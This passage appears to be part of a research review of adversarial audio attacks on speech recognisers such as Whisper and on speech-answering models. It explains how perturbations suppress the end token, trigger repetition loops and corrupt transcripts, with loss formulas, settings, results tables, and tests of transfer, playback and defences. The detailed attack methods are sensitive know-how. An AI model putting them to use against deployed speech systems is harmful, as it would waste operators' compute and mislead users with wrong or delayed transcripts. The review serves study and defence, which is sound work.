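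Whisper slowed down much less under attack. Its average latency rose by 60 to 69%, and random noise didn't slow it at all. Those averages include a few very long transcripts, but most attacked recordings must have stayed close to their normal length. The figure of 40 times comes from a different model, not Whisper.

Haque and colleagues did not measure whether the longer transcripts were correct. Their loss does not depend on whether the words are right, so any errors are a by-product. Gao and colleagues later repeated the attack on five sizes of Whisper. The transcripts averaged 80 to 156 tokens, with word error rates of 31 to 55%. They were longer than those in the original tests, perhaps because the models and settings differed. The error rates show that delaying the end token also disturbs the words before it, though on the smaller models it does so much less than an attack that targets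 the words directly.

The same idea also works on models that turn text into speech. In *TTSlow*, Gao, Chen and colleagues altered the text or the numerical description of the speaker's voice for two such models. This made the speech up to 313% longer on average over 100 sentences. They report a mean success rate of 90.39%, counting an attack as successful if the speech was at least 20% longer than normal.

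### Long answers that keep their meaning

Some newer models take speech as input and generate a spoken answer directly, without a transcript. They also generate one token at a time, but many of the tokens stand for sound. *Never Stop Speaking*, from August 2026, attacks models of this type. It tries to prolong the answer without changing its meaning, so that neither the person who supplied the recording nor the person who hears the reply notices a mistake. The attack uses the sum of four losses.

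The *end-token loss* is a weighted average, over the whole answer, of the end token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Later positions get much more weight because an answer is more likely to end the longer it has run. With the paper's settings, the weight grows from about 4 at the start to about 218 at the last position. Positions where the logit is zero or negative get no weight, on the grounds that the end token has almost no chance there.

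The *length loss* estimates how long the answer should be. If pₜ is the probability of stopping at step t, the expected length is the sum, over all steps, of

t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ₋₁)

and the loss grows with the square of the distance between this sum and the length cap. The product in brackets is the chance of getting as far as step t without stopping.

The *top-k loss* raises the logits of the three most probable tokens at each step. Because probabilities sum to one, raising likely continuations normally leaves less probability for the end token. The loss resembles the runner-up term in *SlothSpeech*, but it has the correct sign and uses three tokens at every step.

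The *semantic loss* compares the original and altered recordings after a speech encoder has turned each into a list of numbers. It is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. This limits the attack to changes that preserve the apparent content of the speech.

The first two losses don't fit together well as printed. The length loss converts a logit of zero into a 50% stopping probability, but the end-token loss ignores such a position as nearly hopeless. The formula for expected length also leaves out answers that never stop. If every pₜ were zero, the model would certainly run to the cap, but the sum would be zero and the loss would be at its maximum. Adding a term for answers that reach the cap would fix this. However, the attack's success depends little on the length loss.

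The paper's main tests used 100 recordings from each of two datasets, OpenSLR and QCRI, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. PGD ran for 200 rounds on each recording, with a peak bound of 0.0001, and altered only the parts that contained speech. That bound is a twentieth of the lower bound in Gao and colleagues' tests, if both papers use the same scale.

| Model | Recording | Answers that reached the cap | Average tokens | Peak memory |
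|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio, 1.5 billion weights | Original | 0% | 198 | 8.9 GB |
| | End-token loss alone, without weights | 79% | 857 | 10.6 GB |
| | All four losses | 87% | 942 | 10.8 GB |
| Fun-Audio-Chat, 8 billion weights | Original | 0% | 214 | 20.3 GB |
| | End-token loss alone, without weights | 77% | 870 | 21.7 GB |
| | All four losses | 84% | 920 | 21.9 GB |

On a third model, Qwen2-Audio, the full attack succeeded on 83% of recordings. It worked equally well when the models always chose the most probable token instead of picking among the top few at random, so its success doesn't depend on random token choices.

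Most of this success comes from suppressing the end token. Removing the end-token loss while keeping the other three cut the success rate from 0.84 to 0.12 and the average answer from 950 to 289 tokens. Removing the length loss reduced success only to 0.79, and removing the top-k loss only to 0.80. Removing the semantic loss had almost no effect on length but lowered answer quality from 4.75 to 3.92 on a five-point scale.

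That quality score is the main evidence that the answers kept their meaning. It comes from ChatGPT, which compared the text of each answer with the text of the normal one. No human listeners rated the answers. The audio was clearly abnormal, with scattered fragments of speech separated by long silences, which accounted for most of the extra tokens. The model gave a correct answer but kept computing and producing audio long after the answer was complete.

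Peak memory rose by only 21% on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. (The paper's text gives 17.26 GB for Fun-Audio-Chat on the original recordings, which would mean a bigger rise, but its table gives 20.26 GB, which fits the 20.29 GB measured with random noise.) A small rise is expected because the weights fill most of the memory whatever the model writes. Eight billion weights take up 16 GB at two bytes each. Memory is therefore a weak measure of this attack. The paper reports no running times, so the best available estimate of the delay is the token count, which rose by a factor of 4.3 to 4.7.

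### Comparing the three outcomes

| Attack | Length of the output | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *Muting Whisper* | From about 18 words to less than one | Almost entirely missing |
| *SlothSpeech*, on Whisper | From 23 tokens to 43 on LibriSpeech, and 80 to 156 in the later repeat | Many errors, which the attack does not control |
| *Never Stop Speaking* | From about 200 tokens to more than 900 | Mostly preserved, followed or interrupted by silence |

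A test that measures only WER would rank the muting attack as the most damaging of the three and could miss the prolonged answers. Muting would even appear to reduce computation if the test counted only tokens. The comparison is limited because *Never Stop Speaking* attacks models that compose an answer, so its results don't show that a recogniser such as Whisper can write a faultless transcript and then keep generating tokens until it reaches its limit.

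The experiments also indicate which errors a joint attack can use. Muting is unsuitable because it raises the probability of the end token, which an efficiency attack has to lower. Word substitutions are compatible with a long transcript, since a decoder can output a wrong word at one step and still delay the end token. The untargeted attacks on Whisper produce substitution errors but change the transcript's length little, so a joint attack would still need a way to lengthen it.

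## Laboratory experiments that attack accuracy and speed together

Nearly all the evidence that one perturbation can make a speech recogniser both wrong and slow comes from a single paper by Gao and colleagues, who used white-box access to attack five Whisper models. Their altered recordings produced transcripts roughly 9 to 18 times the normal length. The word error rate was around 90% on the two smallest models and between 43 and 61% on Whisper-large.

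### Ranking perturbations on two scores

Gao and colleagues look for the perturbation within the peak bound ε that maximises a pair of numbers:

( WER(f(x + δ), y), |f(x + δ)| )

Here f(x + δ) is the transcript of the altered recording, y is the correct text, and the vertical bars count tokens. Nobody can maximise a pair without first deciding which of two pairs is better. Suppose an attacker has found five perturbations for one recording, with these invented scores:

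| Perturbation | WER | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30 |
| B | 95% | 100 |
| C | 90% | 300 |
| D | 50% | 120 |
| E | 40% | 340 |

There is no reason to pick D, because C causes more errors and a longer transcript. The other four are harder to rank because, among them, a higher WER always comes with a shorter transcript. They make up the *Pareto front*, the set of choices that no other choice beats on both scores.

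A *weighted sum* picks one of them by turning each pair into a single number, such as w × WER + tokens/400, where dividing by 400 puts the two scores on a similar scale. With w = 1, C scores highest, at 1.65. With w = 10, A scores highest, and with w = 0.1, E does. B is on the front but can never score highest, because it needs a w below 3.5 to outscore A and a w above 10 to outscore C. A weighted sum can therefore miss some compromises, and the problem does not determine which weight the attacker should use.

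*Strict ordering* ranks the perturbations by one score and uses the other only to break ties. If accuracy comes first, A wins, and the attacker has an ordinary accuracy attack that barely slows the recogniser. Gao and colleagues nevertheless use this rule, taking the perturbations with the highest WER and then choosing the one with the longest transcript. The rule makes more sense when ties are common. Gao and colleagues cap WER at 100%, and on a small model many perturbations can make every word wrong. If a sixth perturbation scored 100% with 250 tokens, strict ordering would choose it over A. Ties at the cap should be much rarer on Whisper-large, where accuracy attacks leave most words intact.

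### A forerunner in text dialogue

Zexin Li, who worked on the Whisper attack, had helped build a similar attack on chatbots three years earlier. *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make three small open models give long, irrelevant replies. The attacker could replace up to five words in the latest message but could not change the earlier conversation. In one example, "Let's talk about food" became "Let's think about food" and "I love fish" became "I like fish". The chatbot still answered that it liked fish, but then mentioned how much it talked in online chat rooms.

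The attack used two losses, one for accuracy, which falls as the expected reply becomes less probable, and one for length, which falls as the end token becomes less probable. It computed new weights for them from their gradients in each round instead of fixing a weight in advance. For example, with an input of only two numbers, the accuracy gradient might be (4, 0) and the length gradient (0, 1). Their sum is (4, 1), and a small step against it mostly lowers the accuracy loss. The method instead uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. In this example, the weights are 1/17 for the accuracy gradient and 16/17 for the length gradient, and the average is about (0.24, 0.94). A small step against this average lowers both losses at the same rate. If the shortest average is zero, the gradients point in opposite directions and no small step can improve both losses. Such a point is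 called *Pareto-stationary*.

Text cannot be changed in tiny steps, so the attack used the combined gradient only to find the words that mattered most. A language model then suggested 50 replacements for each one. The attack discarded candidates that added grammatical errors or changed the meaning too much, and gave priority to those with a high ratio of reply length to the target model's confidence in the expected reply.

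The largest effect was on the model T5, whose replies in one of the four test collections grew from 15 to 39 tokens on average while their BLEU score fell from 7.7 to 4.0. Success rates ranged from 48 to 98% across all the tests, and from 47 to 67% when Li and colleagues replayed messages made for one model on another. However, a message counted as successful if it kept its meaning and lowered the average of three text-overlap scores by any amount, whether or not the reply grew longer.

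An attack on length alone, originally designed for machine translation, did almost as well in the same T5 test. It produced 36 tokens, a BLEU score of 4.5 and a success rate of 90%, compared with 94% for the joint method. BLEU falls when a reply contains words that the reference lacks, so a reply that runs too long scores badly even if it starts well. The two objectives therefore overlap in part because of how the test measures accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the gradient balancing and the joint selection of candidates in tests on another model, BART, success fell by 2 to 9 percentage points.

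In their speech recognition test, Gao and colleagues score only the opening of the transcript, so a loop that follows a correct sentence does not count as an error. An attack on both accuracy and speed therefore has to corrupt the opening and keep the transcript from ending.

### Why the two gradients may conflict

An attacker can cause an error at any position in a 22-token sentence, and almost any wrong word will do, so the gradient of an accuracy loss collects contributions from the whole transcript. Stopping depends on one token at one position, so Gao and colleagues argue that the gradient of a loss targeting it is narrow and usually smaller. If an attacker adds the two losses and follows the gradient of the sum, one loss tends to dominate.

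PGD makes this worse because it keeps only the sign of the gradient. Suppose that, for one number in the recording, the accuracy loss has a slope of +0.9 and the stopping loss has a slope of −0.1. The sum is +0.8, so PGD takes a full step that improves the accuracy loss and worsens the stopping loss. A step improves the stopping loss only where its slope is steeper than the accuracy loss's or the two slopes have the same sign.

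Li and colleagues would give the smaller gradient more weight. Gao and colleagues instead attack accuracy first, in what they call the *repulsion stage*, and then speed, in the *anchoring stage*. They call the method MORE.

The argument is plausible, but they don't report how large the gradients are or how often the gradients conflict. They also don't test the obvious alternative of adding all the losses and optimising them together from the start. Other research gives only indirect guidance. *Objective Soups* (Saif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses conflicting objectives in speech models that both transcribe and translate. It notes that when there are many objectives, it is often hard to find a direction that improves all of them, but a joint attack has only two. *Never Stop Speaking* is a partial counterexample, because its attack adds four losses and still drives most answers to the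 length cap. But none of those losses rewards wrong words, so the attack avoids the conflict that Gao and colleagues describe.

### From a wrong sentence to a doubled one

The repulsion stage is an ordinary accuracy attack with 50 steps of PGD. Its loss is the negative of the *cross-entropy*, which is higher when the recogniser gives the correct transcript a lower probability. For a single token the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so it is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Minimising this loss makes the correct words less probable, without favouring any particular wrong ones.

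Suppose the speaker says "call my mother" and the recogniser now writes "all my brothers". Counting each word as one token, the output is three tokens and then the end token. The anchoring stage begins by removing the end token and writing the rest twice:

all my brothers all my brothers

This six-token sequence becomes the target. For the next several steps, PGD adjusts the perturbation to make these tokens more probable, using positive cross-entropy as the loss. The most important change is at the fourth position, where the recogniser previously wrote the end token and should now write "all". After a fixed number of steps, the attack transcribes the recording again and doubles the new transcript.

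| Anchoring steps | Tokens in current output | Tokens in new target |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3 | 6 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 12 |
| 21–30 | 12 | 24 |
| 31–40 | 24 | 48 |
| 41–50 | 48 | 96 |
| 51–60 | 96 | 192 |
| 61–70 | 192 | 384 |

The table assumes that the recogniser learns each target in full within ten steps. An eighth doubling would exceed Whisper's cap of 448 tokens. If the recogniser learns only part of a target, the next target starts from the shorter text. Gao and colleagues increase the length gradually because they expect that imposing a very long target all at once would make the optimisation unstable.

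The doubled target contains no end token, but it doesn't say what should follow the last word either. A separate loss covers that position:

L = P(end token) − P(strongest rival)

This loss is the gap between the end token and its runner-up, which *SlothSpeech* was also meant to close. Once the loss is negative, the decoder keeps generating tokens. At every anchoring step, the attack adds this loss to the doubling loss and takes the gradient of the sum.

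Neither of these losses uses the correct transcript. The errors persist through the anchoring stage because the text it doubles is already wrong. In the example, every step makes each occurrence of "all my brothers" more probable, including the first. The same procedure applied to an unattacked recording would double "call my mother" and so reinforce the right words.

### Why a loop sustains itself

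Preventing the end token 300 times in a row would be hard for the perturbation alone, but repetition helps. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied why language models that always choose the most probable token so often repeat the same sentence. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". In the second case, the context already contains the continuation, so the model can copy it.

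They tested this on a text model with 750 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources (Wikipedia, books and random strings of tokens), repeated each sentence up to 100 times and measured the probability of every token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities then rose with almost every repetition until they levelled off. The random strings also showed the effect, though sentences that were more probable initially reached high values sooner. They call such repetition counter-intuitive, since only 0.02% of sentences in the training text repeat the one before, and suggest that the model may have learned copying as a shortcut.

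This suggests that an attacker mainly has to start the loop. Each repetition then makes the next more probable, which leaves less probability for the end token. Choosing tokens at random can break the loop, which is why OpenAI's code retries repetitive transcripts at a higher temperature.

Xu and colleagues studied text alone, and Gao and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on Whisper's decoder, which also uses audio. But the transcripts in Gao and colleagues' paper look very much like such loops. For the sentence "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character", the joint attack produced "her mind, her voice, her voice, and her voice", then repeated "and her voice" until the transcript had 334 tokens. In another example, 37 words of garbled text are followed by dozens of copies of "It's a great place."

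In these loops, the decoder usually repeats only a short phrase from the end of the transcript, even though the anchoring stage doubles the whole transcript. The doubling seems to work more by triggering a loop the decoder was already prone to than by teaching it a long text. Suppressing the end token can also trigger such a loop. When Gao and colleagues ran *SlothSpeech* on the sentence about Roman type, the transcript repeated "We're still in a learning career" four times.

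Attacks on other kinds of models use the same weakness. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes a way to trap image-and-text models in endless loops, and the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists LoopLLM, an attack that makes text models generate repetitive output.

### Results on five Whisper models

Gao and colleagues used the first 500 recordings from LJ-Speech and the first 500 from a LibriSpeech test set, all English read aloud. They compared the joint attack with *SlothSpeech* and four accuracy attacks: PGD, two variants that smooth the gradient (MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM), and SAGO, a speech-specific method that some of the same researchers published in 2024. The table leaves out the last three because they did about as well as PGD. Each cell gives the WER and the average number of tokens at 35 dB. Without an attack, WER was 3 to 7% and the transcripts averaged 19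 to 22 tokens.

| Recordings and model | PGD | *SlothSpeech* | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, tiny | 93%, 35 | 47%, 119 | 91%, 296 |
| LibriSpeech, base | 89%, 32 | 55%, 156 | 88%, 300 |
| LibriSpeech, small | 75%, 28 | 38%, 110 | 74%, 214 |
| LibriSpeech, medium | 65%, 27 | 31%, 82 | 64%, 234 |
| LibriSpeech, large | 33%, 22 | 34%, 80 | 54%, 301 |
| LJ-Speech, tiny | 94%, 31 | 47%, 116 | 91%, 297 |
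| LJ-Speech, base | 90%, 30 | 60%, 188 | 90%, 314 |
| LJ-Speech, small | 77%, 23 | 33%, 66 | 74%, 209 |
| LJ-Speech, medium | 65%, 23 | 22%, 101 | 59%, 204 |
| LJ-Speech, large | 27%, 19 | 21%, 35 | 43%, 232 |

On the four smaller models, the joint attack's WER was at most six percentage points lower than PGD's, while its transcripts were roughly 8 to 10 times as long. They were also 1.7 to 6.6 times as long as those from *SlothSpeech*, which attacks only speed. These results suggest that an attacker with full access to a small Whisper model can make it both inaccurate and slow with the same audio. As the recount above showed, the token counts track delay much more closely than they track arithmetic operations.

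Whisper-large behaved differently, with a WER on LibriSpeech of about a third under PGD but 54% under the joint attack. WER was also higher under the joint attack on LJ-Speech and in both tests at 30 dB, with increases of 11 to 20 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The anchoring stage has no accuracy term, and the wrong text from the repulsion stage can explain why errors persist but not why there are more of them. One possible reason is that a loop can begin before the sentence is over and replace words that an accuracy attack would have left alone. In the *SlothSpeech* transcript about Roman type, the recogniser wrote "The Roman type of all these" correctly, then started again from "The Roman type" and never reached the rest. Another possible reason is that the joint attack may have run for more steps than PGD, which the paper does not rule out.

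Gao and colleagues report that a louder perturbation, at 30 dB, generally made the attacks stronger on both measures. For the joint attack, WER did rise in all ten tests, by as much as 16 points on Whisper-medium, but transcripts became shorter in four of them. On LibriSpeech, the average transcript length for Whisper-large fell from 301 tokens to 278. The extra loudness helps to change words, but trapping the decoder in a loop seems to depend on something else.

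### What each loss contributes

Gao and colleagues removed the attack's losses one or two at a time to see which ones matter. They don't name the model for this test, but the figures match those for Whisper-tiny on LJ-Speech.

| Losses in use | WER at 35 dB | Tokens at 35 dB | WER at 30 dB | Tokens at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | 5.3% | 19 | 5.3% | 19 |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 31 | 96.6% | 32 |
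| End token | 47.1% | 116 | 61.6% | 124 |
| Doubling | 7.0% | 270 | 8.0% | 307 |
| End token and doubling | 27.6% | 293 | 34.3% | 297 |
| Accuracy and end token | 92.4% | 121 | 95.7% | 147 |
| Accuracy and doubling | 93.9% | 234 | 96.7% | 269 |
| All three | 90.9% | 297 | 94.8% | 327 |

The row for doubling alone is the most informative. The transcripts ran to 270 tokens, yet their openings had a WER of 7.0%, hardly worse than the 5.3% for the original recordings. Gao and colleagues rightly call this a complete failure of the accuracy attack, but it also shows that an attack can slow a recogniser without making it much less accurate. The recogniser transcribed the sentence almost correctly and then failed to stop. Software that detected the loop and cut it off would recover nearly the right text, and the user would lose only time.

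After the joint attack, cutting off the loop leaves a text in which about nine words in ten are wrong. The same repair rescues the transcript after an attack on speed alone, even though the two transcripts are almost the same length. This difference is the strongest reason to treat the joint attack as a distinct threat, not just a slower accuracy attack. The reason is weaker for Whisper-large, where roughly half the words survived, and Gao and colleagues report no such breakdown for any of the larger models.

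Adding the end-token loss to doubling raised WER from 7.0% to 27.6% but lengthened the transcripts by only 23 tokens. This agrees with the *SlothSpeech* results, in which delaying the end of the transcript also disturbed the words before it. The loss adds more length, 63 tokens, once the accuracy attack has taken effect.

Only two attacks in the table are on the Pareto front at either loudness: the one with all three losses, and the one with only the accuracy and doubling losses. The second is better under the strict ordering that Gao and colleagues set out to follow, because its WER is two to three points higher. Adding the end-token loss, as the full method does, slightly lowers WER but lengthens the transcript. That is a sensible trade for an attacker, but it balances the two scores instead of following the rule in their formula.

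These results show little sign of conflict between the gradients. The full attack comes within three points of the accuracy attack's WER, and its output is slightly longer than what the two speed losses achieve without the accuracy attack. Separating the stages may have resolved the conflict, or the conflict may never have been serious on Whisper-tiny. Only a test that optimised all three losses at once could distinguish between these explanations.

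### Weak points in the evidence

The scoring rule hides some errors and creates others. Cutting each transcript to the length of the correct text stops the loop from inflating WER, which is a reasonable aim, but it can also penalise a transcript twice for one extra word. If the correct text is "please turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "well please turn off the kitchen light", the full transcript has one inserted word and a WER of 17%. Cutting it to six words removes "light" and raises the WER to 33%. A looping transcript that starts with a few extra words will therefore look somewhat worse than it is. The cap at 100%, by contrast, lowers the WER of the worst transcripts.

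At least one printed example doesn't follow the rule. The *SlothSpeech* transcript about Roman type has 5 errors in its first 11 words, or 45%, but Gao and colleagues list its WER as 73%. Another *SlothSpeech* transcript is listed as 32 tokens long but contains 55 words. Four of the five joint-attack transcripts that Gao and colleagues print break off mid-phrase, as they would on reaching a length cap, but their listed lengths range from 303 to 387 tokens. If those transcripts did reach the cap, the decoder produced more tokens than listed, and the delay would be longer than the averages suggest.

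All the results are averages with no measure of spread, which matters for length because a decoder tends either to fall into a loop or to stop more or less normally. The five printed transcripts average about 350 tokens. If every loop were that long and every other transcript kept its normal length of 22 tokens, the averages of 214 tokens on Whisper-small and 301 on Whisper-large would mean that the attack caused loops in nearly 60% and about 85% of recordings. The real shares, which would matter to someone defending a system, could be quite different. Differences of two or three points in WER may also be due to chance.

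The loudness figures are averages as well. The attack uses the same peak bound for every recording, so a quiet speaker gets a lower SNR than a loud one, and some perturbations in the 35 dB test must have been easier to hear than they would be at 35 dB. Taking the first 500 recordings instead of a random sample may also have narrowed the range of voices and subjects. All the LJ-Speech examples that Gao and colleagues print come from a text about the history of printing.

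The paper omits some of the settings needed to repeat the experiments. It gives the number of repulsion steps but not the total number of steps or the step size. It sets a quantity called I to 10 without defining it. This is probably the doubling period, since the worked example in Gao and colleagues keeps one target for steps 0 to 9. It is also unclear how many steps the competing attacks had, so it is hard to tell how much of the joint attack's advantage comes from its design.

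In the test of separate losses, the row for the end-token loss alone matches the *SlothSpeech* row in the main results to the second decimal place, at both loudness levels. The published formulas differ, because *SlothSpeech* also lowers the end token's average score over the whole transcript, and two different attacks on 500 recordings are very unlikely to give exactly the same averages. Either the researchers used their own simpler loss as a stand-in for *SlothSpeech*, or they reused the *SlothSpeech* results for their own loss. In the first case, the real *SlothSpeech* might do better or worse than the table shows.

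The results for unaltered speech contain a smaller error. They should be the same in the 35 dB and 30 dB tables, since the speech isn't perturbed, but the LibriSpeech and LJ-Speech figures for Whisper-base and Whisper-large seem to be swapped between the tables. The WER for Whisper-base on LibriSpeech is 4.90% in one table and 3.77% in the other, and on LJ-Speech it is the reverse. The differences are about one percentage point or less, so they don't affect any of the conclusions.

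These errors cast little doubt on the main finding, because a tenfold increase in length is far larger than any of them. But as of October 2026, no other group seems to have replicated the result, and the code does not seem to be public. Gao and colleagues promise to release the code once the paper is accepted and they have permission. They posted the paper on 5 January 2026 and revised it nine days later. Its public record names no journal or conference, but the paper follows the ethics code of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which suggests they submitted it there. Li and colleagues, by contrast, published their dialogue attack in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2023.

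No newer attack on both the accuracy and speed of a speech recogniser seems to exist. The closest successor, *Never Stop Speaking*, tries to preserve the meaning of the speech. Transcription errors may be a drawback for an attacker who wants to waste computation without being caught.

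## Tests of transfer, playback and defences

The joint attack on Whisper requires the model's weights, and the attacker has to pass the altered file directly to the software. Accuracy attacks often still work without one of these advantages, especially if the attacker has a closely related model. Efficiency attacks have done much worse in the few tests so far. Defences also tend to address either the errors or the delay, but not both. Limiting the length of a transcript doesn't correct its words, and researchers have tested the defences that protect the words mainly against accuracy attacks.

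### Replaying an attack on another model

A black-box attacker can compute the perturbation on an open model, the *surrogate*, and then apply it to the target. How well this works depends heavily on how closely the two models are related.

Many organisations take a public model such as Whisper, continue its training on their own recordings (*fine-tuning*) and keep the new weights private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested how much protection this secrecy gives. They fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of speech in each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed perturbations on the original public models and tried them on the fine-tuned ones. At an SNR of at least 27 dB, the average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. In a separate Polish test, fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points,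 to about 82%.

These attacks targeted only the words. Under attack, the fine-tuned models had an average character error rate of 48.3%. Every surplus character counts as an insertion error, so their transcripts were on average at most about 1.5 times as long as the correct text. By comparison, the white-box joint attack lengthens transcripts roughly tenfold.

Adversarial audio transfers less well between models that differ more. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used Whisper-small as the surrogate for its feature-vocoder attack, which regenerates the speech instead of adding a faint signal. The resulting recordings produced a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, and 40% and 42% on two CTC recognisers, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Most of the older attacks the paper compared barely affected the CTC models.

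Results in the other direction, from CTC models to Whisper, conflict. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four black-box attacks in 12 configurations left Whisper-small's WER within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Jin, Su and colleagues computed three existing attacks on DeepSpeech2 and tested them on Whisper-large-v3, where WER reached 31–60% (*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, 2025). They then added a loss that pulls the recording's low-level acoustic features towards those of a different sentence. This raised WER to 64–78% on Whisper and 46–81% on two commercial services.

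However, Jin and colleagues used perturbations with average SNRs of only 8 to 15 dB. At 8.8 dB, a perturbation's amplitude is more than a third of the speech's, and its energy is about 400 times that of a perturbation at 35 dB. Their main comparison doesn't include random noise of the same loudness, so ordinary noise may account for some of the errors.

The best transfer test for efficiency attacks is in *Never Stop Speaking*, which replayed its recordings across three models that answer speech. Between 7 and 13% of the attacks made a different model run to the length cap, compared with 81 to 87% on the model they were made for. No answer to an unaltered recording reached the cap, so the transfer is probably real but small. If one attack in ten succeeds and the other answers keep their usual length of about 200 tokens, the average length rises only to about 280. *Never Stop Speaking* suggests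 that attacks transfer better between models of similar size, but with 100 recordings per test, the difference between 7 and 13% could be chance.

Gao and colleagues tested their joint attack only on the models it was computed for. Results for the separate attacks suggest that, when replayed, a joint attack would keep more of its transcription errors than of its extra transcript length. A fine-tuned copy of Whisper would be the most informative target for a transfer test, because attacks on accuracy transfer so well to such copies.

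### Loudspeakers, noise and compression

The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change a recording when it is played aloud. The feature-vocoder attack still worked in a small test in which researchers played 100 sentences, spoken by three people, through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 7.5% for the re-recorded originals and 78.2% for the attacked versions. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't name the recogniser used in this test. If it was Whisper-small, the attacker had white-box access to it, so the test didn't measure playback and transfer combined. The attack probably still works after playback because it changes the speech itself rather than adding a faint signal that the room could drown out.

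Attacks that do add a faint signal lose more of their effectiveness. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, attacked a model that listens and speaks at the same time. With white-box access, they forced it to give a reply of their choice in 91.7% of digital trials. The success rate fell to 46.3% in a simulated medium-sized room and to 29.4% with other voices in the background, even though they had optimised the perturbation to work across many rooms.

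The efficiency and joint attacks described so far all used digital input, but a rough calculation shows how they might fare when played through a loudspeaker. *Never Stop Speaking* limits the perturbation's peak to 0.0001. If the largest possible sample is 1, the perturbation is at least 80 dB below it. If a loudspeaker played that largest sample at 85 dB, the perturbation would reach about 5 dB, well below the background level of a quiet room, which is around 30 dB. The smaller of Gao and colleagues' bounds, 0.002, would put the joint attack at about 31 dB, close to the room's background level.

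The noise test in *Never Stop Speaking* supports this estimate. The attack still worked after the researchers added a little random noise, but its success fell as the noise approached the strength of the perturbation. Playback in a room would probably defeat an attack this quiet unless the attacker made it louder or optimised it for playback.

The same paper reports that MP3 compression can weaken the attack substantially, though it gives the results only as a graph. MP3 saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear, such as a faint perturbation. This attack's perturbation is so small that in an ordinary 16-bit audio file it spans at most three steps on either side of zero. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation.

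Heavy compression can remove a perturbation by discarding detail, but it can also make ordinary speech harder to recognise. Nafez and colleagues passed unattacked Polish recordings through AMR-NB, a low-bitrate speech codec, at 6.7 kilobits per second. WER rose from 9.6 to 17.8% on a fine-tuned Whisper-medium and from 12.2 to 29.1% on wav2vec 2.0. AMR-NB is much harsher than a typical MP3.

### Limits on the length of the transcript

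The simplest defence against extra length is a lower length cap. For the two-second command "please turn off the kitchen light", filling the default cap of 224 tokens would take about 3.0 seconds by the earlier timing estimate. A cap of 20 tokens per second of speech would allow 40 tokens, which would take about 0.6 seconds. An attacker who knows the cap can make the recogniser reach it but not exceed it.

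Setting such a cap requires knowing how long the actual speech lasts, because Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds. A *voice activity detector*, software that separates speech from silence, can measure this. The cap may cut off fast speech, or speech in languages that Whisper's vocabulary splits into many tokens. A time limit may similarly cut off a correct transcript that is slow to produce.

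Neither limit corrects the words, so after a joint attack the shortened transcript is still wrong.

A CTC recogniser goes further, because the length of the audio fixes the number of steps. Tests by Nafez and colleagues give some idea of how this protection affects accuracy. Two of their four models use CTC: wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. After fine-tuning, the average WER across the three languages was 15.6% for Whisper-medium, 15.9% for MMS and 18.3% for wav2vec 2.0, so switching from Whisper-medium to MMS would have barely reduced accuracy. The transferred accuracy attack raised the WER of both MMS and Whisper-medium to about 93%, so bounded decoding did not keep the transcripts accurate.

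Gao and colleagues suggest detecting repetition during decoding, but they don't test this. A detector could stop the decoder when the same phrase appears three times in a row. If the decoder produced a 22-token sentence and then began repeating a four-token phrase, the transcript would end after 34 tokens. The delay would be about 0.5 seconds, instead of 4 seconds for a 300-token transcript. However, the detector would also cut some real repetition, for instance in songs and chants.

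An attacker who knew about the detector would avoid loops. In Gao and colleagues' test of the separate losses, leaving out the doubling loss cut the average transcript from 297 tokens to 121, still more than six times the normal length. Some of those transcripts probably contained loops too, so an attack that avoided them completely might lengthen transcripts less.

A repetition detector for text may also miss the prolonged answers in *Never Stop Speaking*, because most of their extra tokens produce silence. A voice activity detector on the model's output could stop an answer after several seconds of silence. The attacker would then have to fill the silence with speech-like sound, which might be harder to do without changing the answer's meaning.

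### Whisper's retry rule

Under the retry rule described earlier, OpenAI's code makes up to six decoding attempts and checks a transcript's compression and token probabilities only after each attempt has finished.

The compression test works because a compressor can replace a repeated phrase with a short reference to an earlier copy. When compressed, ten copies of a sentence take little more space than one, so they compress by a factor of nearly ten. Three copies should usually be enough to exceed the limit of 2.4. The test is therefore good at catching loops like those in the joint attack, but only after the decoder has spent time producing them.

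The table applies the earlier timing estimate to one 30-second window with the default limit of 224 tokens.

| What happens | Tokens written | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal transcript | 22 | 0.4 s |
| One looping attempt, with no retry rule | 224 | 3.0 s |
| One looping attempt, then a normal one | 246 | 3.3 s |
| Six looping attempts | 1,344 | 17.9 s |

In the worst case, one bad segment triggers six encoder runs and 1,344 decoder passes, and takes about 50 times as long as a normal transcript. If the second attempt succeeds, the retry adds only 0.4 seconds and removes the loop.

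Even an accuracy attack could cause a delay through the retry rule. If the perturbation makes the recogniser assign a low probability to every word, the transcript may fail the probability test even though it is short. Six attempts of 35 tokens, the average length under PGD on Whisper-tiny, would take about 3.2 seconds. This figure is calculated from the rule and assumes that the attacked transcripts fail the test.

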